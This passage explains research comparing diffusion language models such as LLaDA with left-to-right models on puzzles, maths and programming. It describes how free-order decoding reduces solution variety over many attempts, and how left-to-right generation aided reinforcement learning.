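Diffusion models do well on some other problems in which distant parts of the answer constrain one another. Wang and colleagues' diffusion models solved nearly all the Sudoku puzzles in their test, while left-to-right models of the same size solved none. But left-to-right models did better at inferring a linear rule from 20 examples and applying it to new inputs. When each input had 20 numbers, the left-to-right model reached almost zero error, while standard diffusion training was unstable and left large errors.

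Comparisons between full-sized language models are less clear. Trainin and colleagues found that diffusion models beat next-token models on Countdown and Sudoku. But on a trip-planning test, DiffusionGemma did much worse than the other models, partly because the scoring program couldn't parse its answers. The models also differ in size and training, so the researchers don't attribute the results to diffusion alone.

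Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, avoided this problem by comparing two writing orders with the same trained model. They had LLaDA and two other diffusion models solve maths and programming problems either in free order, filling in the highest-confidence tokens first, or strictly from left to right. With one attempt per problem, free order was competitive and often better, but as the number of attempts grew, left-to-right writing solved more problems than free order. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the programming test HumanEval, LLaDA solved 21.3% of the problems only when writing from left to right and 0.6% only in free order. Giving LLaDA more freedom to choose the order reduced the number of problems it solved over many attempts.

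LLaDA most often skipped words such as "Therefore" and "Since". Several different arguments could follow at these points, so the word is hard to predict. When the model can write tokens in any order, it fills in easier ones further on first, and the surrounding text then determines which word fits. Ni and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty about these words had dropped sharply by the time it wrote them. Writing left to right forces the model to choose a word where the arguments diverge, so repeated attempts explore more of the arguments.

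In the path puzzle, filling in the easiest token first is the right method because the goal is given and the easiest unknown node is the one next to it. In a maths problem, the answer is unknown, and filling in a token that looks easy may commit the model to an argument it hasn't checked.

This loss of variety matters most for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. Ni and colleagues therefore had LLaDA generate text from left to right during reinforcement learning, without adding a causal mask. After training, it scored 89.1% on GSM8K, which compares well with more complicated methods that let the model generate tokens in any order, and it could still fill in several tokens at once.
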